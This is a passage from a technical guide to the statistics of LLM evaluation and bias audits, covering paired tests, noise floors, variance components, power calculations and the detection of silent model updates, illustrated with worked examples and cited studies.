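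With 460 discordant pairs, we would expect 230 in each direction by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10.7. The observed 280 is 50 above this, or 4.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 100,000 experiments. The flip rate is much weaker evidence of the same effect. Even if the evaluator knows the floors exactly, the 460 flips are only ten above the 450 expected from the floors, or 0.6 standard deviations.

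The discordant pairs also provide an estimate of the effect, which is the difference between 280 and 180 divided by 1,000 cases, or ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. Signed tests are much better at finding small shifts because the estimate grows in proportion to the effect rather than to its square.

The McNemar test requires independent cases, so evaluators shouldn't enter ten runs of one patient as ten pairs. If they have repeated runs, they can calculate the difference in the share of "yes" answers for each case and apply a paired t-test or a bootstrap over cases. The McNemar test also requires enough discordant pairs. With four, p is 0.125 even if all four change in the same direction, and p can fall below 0.05 only with six or more.

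#### Regression when the edit can go both ways

A gender swap changes some patients from male to female and others from female to male. If the model favours one gender, the two swaps should push its answers in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues use this in a regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of an answer under the swapped prompt minus its log-odds under the baseline prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The indicator $s_i$ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how far a swap to female moves the log-odds.

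Suppose swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.8 on average and swaps to male raise them by 0.2. With equal numbers of each, $\beta$ is −0.5, the average of −0.8 and −0.2 (the male shift with its sign reversed). The remaining shift of −0.3 occurs whichever way the swap goes, so it probably reflects the change in wording rather than gender. With unequal numbers, this common shift would distort $\beta$ unless the regression includes an intercept. If 80% of the swaps were to female, for example, the regression without an intercept would give a $\beta$ of −0.68.

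Yang and colleagues applied this method to short professional biographies, using balanced groups, and found a gender effect that hardly changed the flip rate. They also fitted a version that predicts the log-odds under each prompt from the log-odds under the original prompt and the signed indicator. Because that version uses each biography more than once, its standard errors have to account for the similarity between rows from the same biography. The two versions gave nearly identical estimates.

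The test was one-sided, so it looked for an effect only in the direction predicted beforehand. An evaluator who chooses the direction after seeing the results doubles the false positive rate.

#### Paraphrases can also have a direction

A signed effect can also come from the wording, such as a more formal tone. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on questions about pain treatment, paraphrases alone significantly shifted its average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, before correction for multiple tests.

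Suppose that in the example of 1,000 cases, paraphrasing raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.36, while the targeted edit raises it to 0.40. The evaluator can compare the answers to the edited prompts directly with the answers to the paraphrases. On average, only the edited prompt gets a "yes" in 256 cases, and only the paraphrase does in 216. The difference of 40 cases is 1.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.7 when the edited prompts are compared with the original prompts.

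The evaluator has to test the difference between the edit's effect and the paraphrase's effect directly. If each is only tested separately against the original, the edit could be just above the threshold for significance and the paraphrase just below it, even though the two had almost the same effect.

#### Opposing effects can cancel

Suppose the edit raises the probability of a yes from 0.30 to 0.40 in 500 cases and lowers it from 0.40 to 0.30 in the other 500. On average, 230 answers change from no to yes and 230 from yes to no. A signed test does not detect a shift, even though the edit affects every case. This could happen if a model admits women more often for one kind of complaint and less often for another.

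The flip rate is still 0.46, since squared shifts don't cancel, but its excess over the floor is too small to detect here. The evaluator can run a signed test within groups of cases chosen in advance, such as chest pain and abdominal pain. The evaluator can also run every prompt many times and apply the permutation test, which responds to shifts in either direction. Identifying which patients are affected also requires repeated runs of both prompts.

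### Using the same random numbers for both prompts

Before testing, evaluators who control the sampling software can remove much of the noise with coupled sampling, which uses the same random numbers for the original and edited prompts. Yang and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including one in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026).

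Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below the model's probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.30 with the original prompt and 0.40 with the changed prompt, and both runs use the same random numbers, the answers differ only when the number falls between 0.30 and 0.40. In 1,000 cases, we would expect about 100 flips, all from no to yes. With independent random numbers, we would expect about 460 flips, in both directions. Running the original prompt twice with the same random numbers would produce no flips, apart from differences caused by the serving system.

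This method preserves the deployed model's probabilities, unlike a test at temperature 0. A shift in probability from 0.30 to 0.40 produces flips in 10% of cases, equal to the size of the shift. The flip-rate identity no longer applies because it assumes independent runs.

Coupling works less well for long answers. Once the two outputs differ by a token, the model computes its next probabilities from different texts, and the same random numbers may select unrelated words. Coupling also doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, so Yang and colleagues treat coupled sampling and paraphrase baselines as complementary. The comparison will be unfair if the evaluator couples only the edited prompt, and not the paraphrase, to the original.

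### Checking the test with known answers

A positive control is an edit that should change the output, and a negative control is one that shouldn't. Together they help show whether a test can detect an effect and whether it raises false alarms.

For a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in the MedPerturb descriptions and asked the Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer for 87% of patients and the 70B model for 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than those for the paraphrases, and the differences were significant on all five measures for both models. This control shows that the test can detect a very large effect, but not whether it would detect a modest one.

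Their negative control was the extra year of age, with the same question. In the 8B model, the effect was not significant on four of the five measures and barely significant on KL (p = 0.046). That isn't surprising, because five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. A single negative control is also too little to estimate the false positive rate, so it would be better to test many irrelevant edits and count the significant results.

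Bellibatlu and colleagues learned from a small pilot that a negative control can be faulty. They ran four vignettes once under each condition and compared six actions per vignette. A prompt meant to be identical to the original changed 5 of 24 decisions, almost as many as the 6 that changed when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid. Changing the patient's eye colour altered only 2.

The team then discovered that the original prompts differed from the others. The model had declined a request at the prescribing step, and the repeated request added an explanation that the patients were synthetic. The team did not use the pilot to make any claim about bias.

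A positive control is especially important when a study reports no effect. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories influence eight models that decide on loans, grade appeals and emergency priority according to explicit rules. As a positive control, the researchers also changed facts that mattered under the rules, such as raising an applicant's credit score from 672 to 700 when the rule required 680, to check that the models could change their decisions at all.

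The models made the correct new decision in 82.2% of these checks. They did so almost always in the financial and medical scenarios, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals. The absence of an effect from emotional stories in those two appeals is weaker evidence of robustness, because the models often failed to respond to relevant facts as well.

### Correcting for many tests

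An evaluator who tests four edits on three questions runs 12 tests for each measure. If no edit has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the 12 tests at or below 5%.

Yang and colleagues applied this correction separately to each measure and model, so their 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases formed ten groups of 12. Each group has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across all ten would be up to about 40%. The real chance is probably lower because the five measures use the same outputs, but readers should still know which tests a correction covers.

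Bonferroni can be too strict for a large exploratory audit. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times $0.05/m$, and counts that result and every one before it as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300, Benjamini-Hochberg counts the first four as significant, while Bonferroni counts only the first.

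Comparisons that share an original prompt are not independent, because one unusual run of that prompt affects all of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid when this dependence makes the tests err in the same direction. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any kind of dependence. FairMedAgent, the test software of Bellibatlu and colleagues, includes both.

### When a null result shows that an effect is small

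A nonsignificant result can come from a tiny effect or from too little data. To show that an effect is small, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose a margin, which is the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The test then checks whether the data rule out effects beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Using the 95% interval is stricter.

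Chun and Elkins compared approval rates between prompts containing an emotional story and prompts containing neutral text of about the same length. They set a margin of ±3 percentage points for the difference. Across all eight models, the difference was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to +1.4. The whole interval lies within the margin, which supports the claim that the average effect is small. A non-significant p-value would not have supported that claim.

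They justified the margin by comparing it with tolerances in practice. They say US lending regulators set thresholds at 4% to 5% differences in approval rates, emergency triage staff disagree on about 5% of classifications, and grading policies often round by two or three points. The margin could be too generous for an audit of group bias, since a lender with 100,000 applicants from one group could wrongly reject 3,000 of them without exceeding it.

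The average also combines models with different results. Mistral-7B approved fewer cases after an emotional story, with a difference of −2.6 points and an interval of −4.5 to −0.5. The interval extends beyond the margin, so the effect may not be practically negligible. Although the interval also excludes zero, it doesn't firmly establish an effect, because missing answers could account for the difference. Mistral failed to return usable answers more often with neutral text (24.6%) than with emotional stories (17.8%).

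In an additional set of immigration cases, Chun and Elkins found a shift of +0.8 points that was statistically significant but within the margin. Both results can hold because an effect can be real and still too small to matter by the chosen standard.

A small average shift could also hide opposing effects in different cases. Chun and Elkins report that 194 of 6,734 matched pairs of decisions flipped (2.9%), about 88 to the more favourable decision and 106 to the less favourable one. That split is 1.3 standard errors from even, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only nine scenarios. The low flip rate limits how large any opposing effects could be in these scenarios. However, the scenarios have clear correct answers under the stated rules, and emotional stories might influence borderline cases more.

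Equivalence margins are harder to interpret for flip rates, because the excess depends on the square of the shift. The 95% interval for the 8B model's excess on MedQA reached +3.1 percentage points. If the floors under the gender swap and the paraphrase are equal, an excess that large could mean the gender swap moved 18 percentage points of probability from one answer to another on every question. A margin of three points on the flip rate would therefore allow large changes in a model's answers, so evaluators should set the margin on the shift in probability.

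## Deciding how many cases, wordings and runs to use

An evaluator who can make 2,000 model calls could run 2,000 cases once each, run 200 cases ten times each, or write five wordings of each of 200 cases and run each wording twice. In the example below, the first design gives a result about three times as precise as the other two, but the best design depends on where the variation in the answers comes from.

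Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study test scores and human raters, splits this variation into variance components. An evaluation of a language model has at least three. The case component is the variation between cases, such as when some patients are sicker than others. The wording component is the variation between wordings of the same case, and the run component is the variation between runs of the same wording. An evaluator estimates the components in a pilot study and uses them to predict the precision of designs with different numbers of cases, wordings and runs.

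If the evaluator draws $N$ cases, writes $W$ wordings of each and runs every wording $R$ times, the variance of the average answer is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{NW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NWR}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. More runs reduce only the last term, while more cases reduce all three.

Suppose a model recommends admission for 30% of patients. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a single answer has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose 0.16 of this comes from cases, 0.02 from wordings and 0.03 from runs.

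| Cases | Wordings per case | Runs per wording | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.029 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.010 |

Running each of the 200 cases ten times lowers the standard error by only 7%, while doubling the number of cases lowers it by 29%. Even with unlimited wordings and runs, 200 cases would leave a standard error of 0.028.

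For yes-or-no answers, two runs of the same wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a single run has variance $p(1-p)$, so the rerun floor is twice the run component, or 6% in this example. If the wordings are typical paraphrases, the paraphrase floor is twice the sum of the wording and run components, or 10%.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured how much repeated runs can reduce the variance of a model's score on real programming problems. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that tests solutions automatically, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. They divided the variance of a single-run score by the variance that would remain after unlimited runs. The median ratio was 1.34, and the highest was 1.71. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's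 by more than 23%.

Repetition helped so little because, on average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The temperature was also low, at 0.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that the ratio would be higher on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

### When all cases share a template

The formula above assumes that each case has its own wordings. Many evaluators instead put every case into the same template, such as fixed instructions followed by a patient description. If the instructions make the model slightly more willing to admit everyone, adding patients doesn't average out this error. With $W$ templates that all cases share, the variance becomes

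$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}\times\text{template}}}{NW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NWR}$$

The template component measures how much the model's average answer varies between templates. The case-by-template component measures how much a template's effect varies between cases. The template component's term does not contain $N$.

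Suppose that, of the wording component of 0.02, 0.001 is common to all cases and 0.019 is specific to each case. Even this small common part gives the average answer a standard deviation of about three percentage points between templates. With one template, the standard error is 0.045 for 200 cases and still 0.033 for 2,000 cases. A calculation that ignored the template would give 0.010 for 2,000 cases.

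Running 200 cases once with each of five templates gives a standard error of 0.032, slightly lower than 2,000 cases with one template would give, and takes half as many calls. Splitting the 200 cases among the five templates, 40 to each, lowers the standard error from 0.045 with one template to 0.035 without extra calls.

A grader that scores every case causes the same problem. Messing tested this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Three judge models each rated every pair with five versions of the instructions. With samples of 2,000 pairs, a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one version contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time, instead of about 95%. A larger sample narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination, which could differ from the overall average.

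Messing used the estimated variance components to compare possible designs for the safety benchmark where most of the variance came from the judges. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many calls. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight runs would reduce the standard error only slightly further, and would require 120 times as many calls as the design with one judge and one prompt.

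### Comparing two versions of the same case

A bias audit usually compares the original and edited prompts for the same case, so differences in how sick the patients are cancel out. If the two prompts use the same wording apart from the edit, the general effect of that wording cancels out too. The remaining variation comes from differences between repeated runs of each prompt and from differences in how strongly the edit affects each case.

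Suppose the edit's effect has a variance of 0.01 between cases, which is a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With a run component of 0.03 for each prompt, the variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{0.01 + 2 \times 0.03/R}{N}$$

With 200 cases and one run of each prompt, the standard error is 0.019. With separate groups of 200 patients for the two prompts, it would be about 0.046. Ten runs of each prompt lower the paired standard error to 0.009. Repetition helps much more than before because most of the remaining variance comes from the runs.

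New cases are still the best use of each call. Running 2,000 cases once with each prompt takes as many calls as running 200 cases ten times and gives a standard error of 0.006, but few evaluators have 2,000 suitable clinical cases.

Wang found a similar pattern in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, generating the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. For example, HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeated runs, two models with about 50% accuracy on it must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

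These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who measured the precision of one model's score rather than the difference between two models. Wang used only tests that have correct answers, so the balance could differ in a bias audit.

### Calculating the standard error

The simplest way to get a standard error is to average the scores for each case, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of cases. The averages include any remaining noise from wordings and runs, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the variance components first. For a paired comparison, the evaluator does the same with the difference in average score for each case. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends both methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

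Related cases need a further correction. Several questions may refer to the same text, or several vignettes may describe the same patient at different ages. Such a group is called a cluster. The clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $n$ is the total number of questions. To get $D_c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average score from each score in cluster $c$ and adds up the differences. If scores in the same cluster tend to be on the same side of the average, these differences accumulate and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. For a paired comparison, the evaluator uses differences in place of scores.

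The clustering correction can be large. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

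#### Two mistakes with repeated runs

Evaluators sometimes treat every run as a separate case. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 problems five times, giving 495 runs per model and prompt. Treating these runs as independent gave confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the original 99 problems, because they included differences in difficulty that don't matter when the problems stay the same. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

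The opposite mistake is to count only the variation between reruns of the whole evaluation. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, publishes intervals based only on this variation, and they separate 4 of 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software around the model, no pair was clearly separated.

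#### Small samples

Most of these intervals rely on a normal approximation, which assumes that the averages from many repeats of the study would follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable with thousands of cases. They find that it usually makes intervals much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases, where they recommend other frequentist or Bayesian methods.

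If an edit flips the answer in one of 30 cases, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of −3% to 10% for the flip rate, which can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from about 1% to 17%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all flip rates as equally likely is almost the same. Both alternatives assume independent cases, so neither corrects for clusters.

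### Why published shares are not interchangeable

Studies often report what percentage of the variance comes from each source. These percentages depend on what the study averaged or compared, so an evaluator can't simply copy them. In the invented example, with the same model and the same run component throughout, runs account for 14% of the variance of a single answer, 2% of the variance of an average over ten runs per case, and 86% of the variance of a paired difference with one run of each prompt.

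Two studies of MMLU, the multiple-choice test, reached very different estimates of how much variance comes from the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation and personas, or by paraphrasing the text. They then tested eight models and split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. On MMLU, the versions accounted for more than half of the variance, whereas Messing attributed only 2.7% to prompts.

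One reason for the gap is that Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of single answers, while Messing divided up the variance of an average over 200 questions, four prompts and eight runs. Averaging removed most of the variation within each question. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their figure includes rerun noise, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of the changes. Across all benchmarks, their figure was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

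The kind of rewording also matters. In the multiple-choice tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typo, lowered accuracy by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by about 1 point or less for every model except GPT-5, which lost almost 6.

Messing used four versions of the instructions and left out a fifth, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses to the fifth version were so long that the system cut them off. Counting these as wrong answers would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

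Temperature affects how much of the variance comes from the choice of questions and how much from the runs. In Wang's comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8, but the total was about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains why, using true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the run variance disappears and the variance between questions triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

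#### Shares that depend on what the evaluator includes

One unusual group of answers can change a study's result. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands. The questions were in eight languages and went to three providers, and a separate program scored each answer's sentiment. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for only 1.5%. When Żatuchin removed the English answers, the share for language fell to 5.1%.

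English accounted for one eighth of the answers but for 591 of the 668 negative scores. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the scoring program may have treated English differently. Its developers had trained it to score sentiment in tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages that the training data included.

The remaining 69% of the variance includes both rerun noise and the effects of combinations of factors, such as a brand that gets a worse score in only one language. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier version's advice about how to divide a budget between languages, prompts and runs.

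The property being measured also matters. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts on several properties. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in the scores, but for sentiment they accounted for 74%.

#### Why there is no standard number of runs

Generalizability theory also provides a measure of reliability, the coefficient $G$:

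$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/R}$$

$G$ is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between the questions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, calculated it for the number of brands that models mention in their recommendations. With five runs, $G$ was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. The 250 questions produced very different numbers of brands, so rerun noise hardly obscured the differences between them. A bias audit compares versions of the same question, so the lower figure is more relevant.

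The number of runs needed to reach a $G$ of 0.80 is four times the run variance divided by the variance between questions. This gives one run for the 250 questions and about 54 for the gift question. However, the 95% interval for the gift question's $G$ is 0 to 0.52, so these data can't establish how many runs that question needs.

The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them after discovering that the figures they were based on came from a program that generates artificial data. The current version recommends a pilot study instead. Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the method.

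### From components to a number of cases

To plan a study, the evaluator first chooses the smallest effect that the study should be able to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for comparing two prompts on the same cases:

$$N = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest effect to detect, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect between cases. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run components for the two prompts, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. The first factor depends on the significance level and the power, and is 7.85 for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

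With the components from the paired example, detecting a shift of five percentage points takes 220 cases with one run of each prompt. Running each prompt five times reduces this to 70 cases but raises the total number of calls from 440 to 700. Detecting a shift of two percentage points takes 1,374 cases with one run of each prompt.

The formula is sensitive to its inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with no run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. It bases its advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions on this result. However, the calculation uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, while the stated correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the number to 727.

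If the number of cases is fixed, the evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times the standard error for the same significance level and power. In the paired example, the minimum detectable effect with 16 cases is about 19 percentage points with one run of each prompt and 9 points with ten. These figures are probably optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor with so few cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the minimum detectable effect and the rerun floor beside its estimates, which helps readers judge its null results.

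#### Planning from the noise floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues offer a simpler rule based on discordant pairs, which the McNemar test needs to detect a direction. If an edit has no effect, the expected number of discordant pairs is the number of cases times the rerun floor. The number of cases needed to expect 25 discordant pairs is therefore 25 divided by the floor. They calculated 184 cases from the 13.6% floor in their first four vignettes, and 289 from the later floor of 8.7%.

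The number of cases needed also varies greatly between actions. The rule gives 140 cases for advising caution with controlled substances and 1,125 for moving a patient to intensive care. With the 289 cases based on the pooled floor, an evaluator would expect only about six discordant pairs for intensive care, the fewest that can give a significant result.

The rule doesn't include the effect size, so it isn't a power calculation, as Bellibatlu and colleagues make clear. With 25 discordant pairs, the McNemar test is significant only if at least 18 go in the same direction. For the test to have 80% power, an edit would have to send more than three quarters of the discordant pairs in one direction. About half of all studies will also end up with fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

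A power calculation can even give the opposite ranking. If the edit shifts the probability of "yes" equally in every case and each prompt runs once, the two run components in the formula add up to the average rerun floor $f$, and 80% power then requires $7.85f/\delta^2$ cases.

| Rerun floor | Cases to expect 25 discordant pairs | Cases for 80% power to detect a five-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 184 | 427 |
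| 8.7% | 289 | 272 |

When the effect is small, most discordant pairs are noise, so a real shift is easier to detect in a more stable model. The rule still gives a higher number of cases for such a model, because the model produces fewer discordant pairs.

The figure of 272 cases depends on several assumptions. The floor was estimated at 8.7%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 11.7%, which corresponds to a range of 176 to 368 cases. If the edit's effect also varies between cases with a variance of 0.01, the number rises from 272 to 304. If the evaluator tests 12 outcomes with a Bonferroni correction, it rises from 272 to 476.

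### Running a pilot and pricing the design

The evaluator can estimate the components in a pilot that runs both prompts on a sample of cases, with at least two wordings and two runs of each wording. The sample should include difficult cases, since a pilot with only clear ones will underestimate the run component. If the main study will use a grader, the pilot should use it too.

The variance between case averages in a pilot includes some run noise, which the evaluator has to subtract. In the paired example with five runs of each prompt, the differences between the case averages have a variance of 0.022. Run noise accounts for 0.012 of this, and real differences in the edit's effect between cases account for the other 0.010. Wang tested this correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of the variance between questions had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000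 questions.

The best number of runs also depends on what a new case costs. If creating a case costs $c_p$ and each further run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

runs per case. Suppose a clinician's work on one vignette costs as much as 20 model calls. To estimate how often the model recommends admission, using the first example with one wording per case, the evaluator should run each vignette about twice. To estimate the effect of a targeted edit, using the paired example, each prompt should run about eight times, even though each repetition now takes two calls.

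These numbers don't need to be exact. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if they kept five runs per problem, their confidence intervals would be 1.3% wider than the best possible if a new problem cost ten times what they had assumed, and 9% wider if it cost a tenth as much.

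## Telling a changed model from a noisy one over time

An evaluation with hundreds of cases can take weeks, and the provider may meanwhile update the model or its serving system without changing the model's name. Results from two dates can then differ because of chance, a real change in the system, or both. Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that the system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

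*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes, which gives a rough rate of 0.86 per year for each endpoint (one model as served by one provider). At that rate, a month-long evaluation has about a 7% chance of spanning a change. The rate ranged from zero for OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per year for Fireworks endpoints, and 34 of the 37 changes affected models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to share details and two didn't reply.

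The question drew wide attention in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared ChatGPT's answers in March and June and reported that it had become worse at some tasks. Critics objected that the study had partly mistaken a change of format for a loss of ability. For example, the later version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that code as unusable. The two versions were also publicly known to be different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, so the comparison was not evidence of a silent update.

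### A monitoring procedure

To separate a changed model from a noisy one, an evaluator can check whether answers differ more between dates than within each date:

1. Choose a set of anchor prompts, which stay the same on every date. Fix the settings and the scoring program too.
2. Run every anchor prompt several times on each date, in separate conversations.
3. Calculate the rerun floor for each date.
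4. Compare the runs from one date with the runs from the other to get the flip rate between dates.
5. Record the time of each call and any version information that the service returns, and save the raw outputs.
6. In the evaluation itself, run all versions of a case close together in time and in random order.

The anchor prompts should resemble the evaluation's cases and include borderline ones, because a small change in the model rarely changes the result on a clear case. Saving the raw outputs lets the evaluator rescore the outputs from both dates if the answer format changes.

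Version information helps, but it can't replace the runs. A dated version name is meant to fix the model, but the serving system behind it can still change. Configuration identifiers can vary so much between calls that an unfamiliar one on a later date is weak evidence of a change. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this much variation on the commercial service they tested. They advise measuring the noise floor again whenever the endpoint may have changed, since the old floor may no longer apply.

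The random order in the last step prevents a change in the model from affecting only one group's results. Suppose an evaluator runs all the prompts about men in March and all those about women in April, and an update in between raises the probability of "admit" from 0.30 to 0.36 for everyone. The results would show a false gender gap of six percentage points. With the prompts in random order, the update would raise both groups' rates by about the same amount. If the update affects men and women differently, the result is an average over two systems, and the evaluator should report the periods before and after the update separately.

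### Comparing two dates

An evaluator might run 400 yes-or-no anchor prompts on two dates and find that, on each date, two runs of the same prompt differ 6% of the time. If nothing has changed, a run from the first date and a run from the second should also differ on 6% of the prompts, or 24. The standard deviation of this count is √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 4.7. If the two runs differ on 44 prompts, the count is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected value, which is very unlikely to be chance.

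This calculation treats the floor as known. If the evaluator instead estimated it from one separate pair of runs on each date, the uncertainty in that estimate would raise the standard deviation to about 5.8, and the excess would be 3.4 standard deviations.

The 20 extra flips are five percentage points above the floor. By the flip-rate identity, this excess equals the average squared shift in the probability of "yes", so the root-mean-square shift is √0.05, or about 0.22. The probability could have moved by about 22 percentage points on every prompt, or the answer could have reversed completely on 20 prompts and stayed the same on the rest. Running the flipped prompts more times would help distinguish these possibilities.

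As with targeted edits, a small shift hardly changes the flip rate, but a signed test can detect it if most answers move in the same direction. The evaluator should also compare the noise floors on the two dates. Suppose a model always answers "no" to a prompt, and then 16% of requests start going to faulty servers that always answer "yes". The flip rate between dates would be only 2.6 points above the average of the two floors, but the floor would rise from zero to 27% because runs on the second date would disagree with each other.

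A noise floor measured in one short session can be too low for comparing results across dates. If server load varies more between days than within an hour, answers may too, even without a model update. Running the anchor prompts on several dates before the evaluation starts shows how much day-to-day variation is normal.

### The study of baseline behavioural drift

The word "drift" can also refer to variation between runs. Nicholson defines baseline behavioural drift as the variation in a model's outputs when the same prompt is run repeatedly without instructions meant to stabilise the outputs. Nicholson tested GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a local machine. The prompts asked for summaries, advice, and texts written in a given style or under light or strict constraints. Each prompt was run 20 or 30 times. The GPT-4o mini runs took place in May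 and June 2025.

Nicholson's main measure was the unique fraction, which is the number of different texts divided by the number of runs:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, temperature 0 | Llama, temperature 0 | GPT-4o mini, temperature 0.7 | Llama, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical each time | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slightly reworded | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Previous answer fed back in | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

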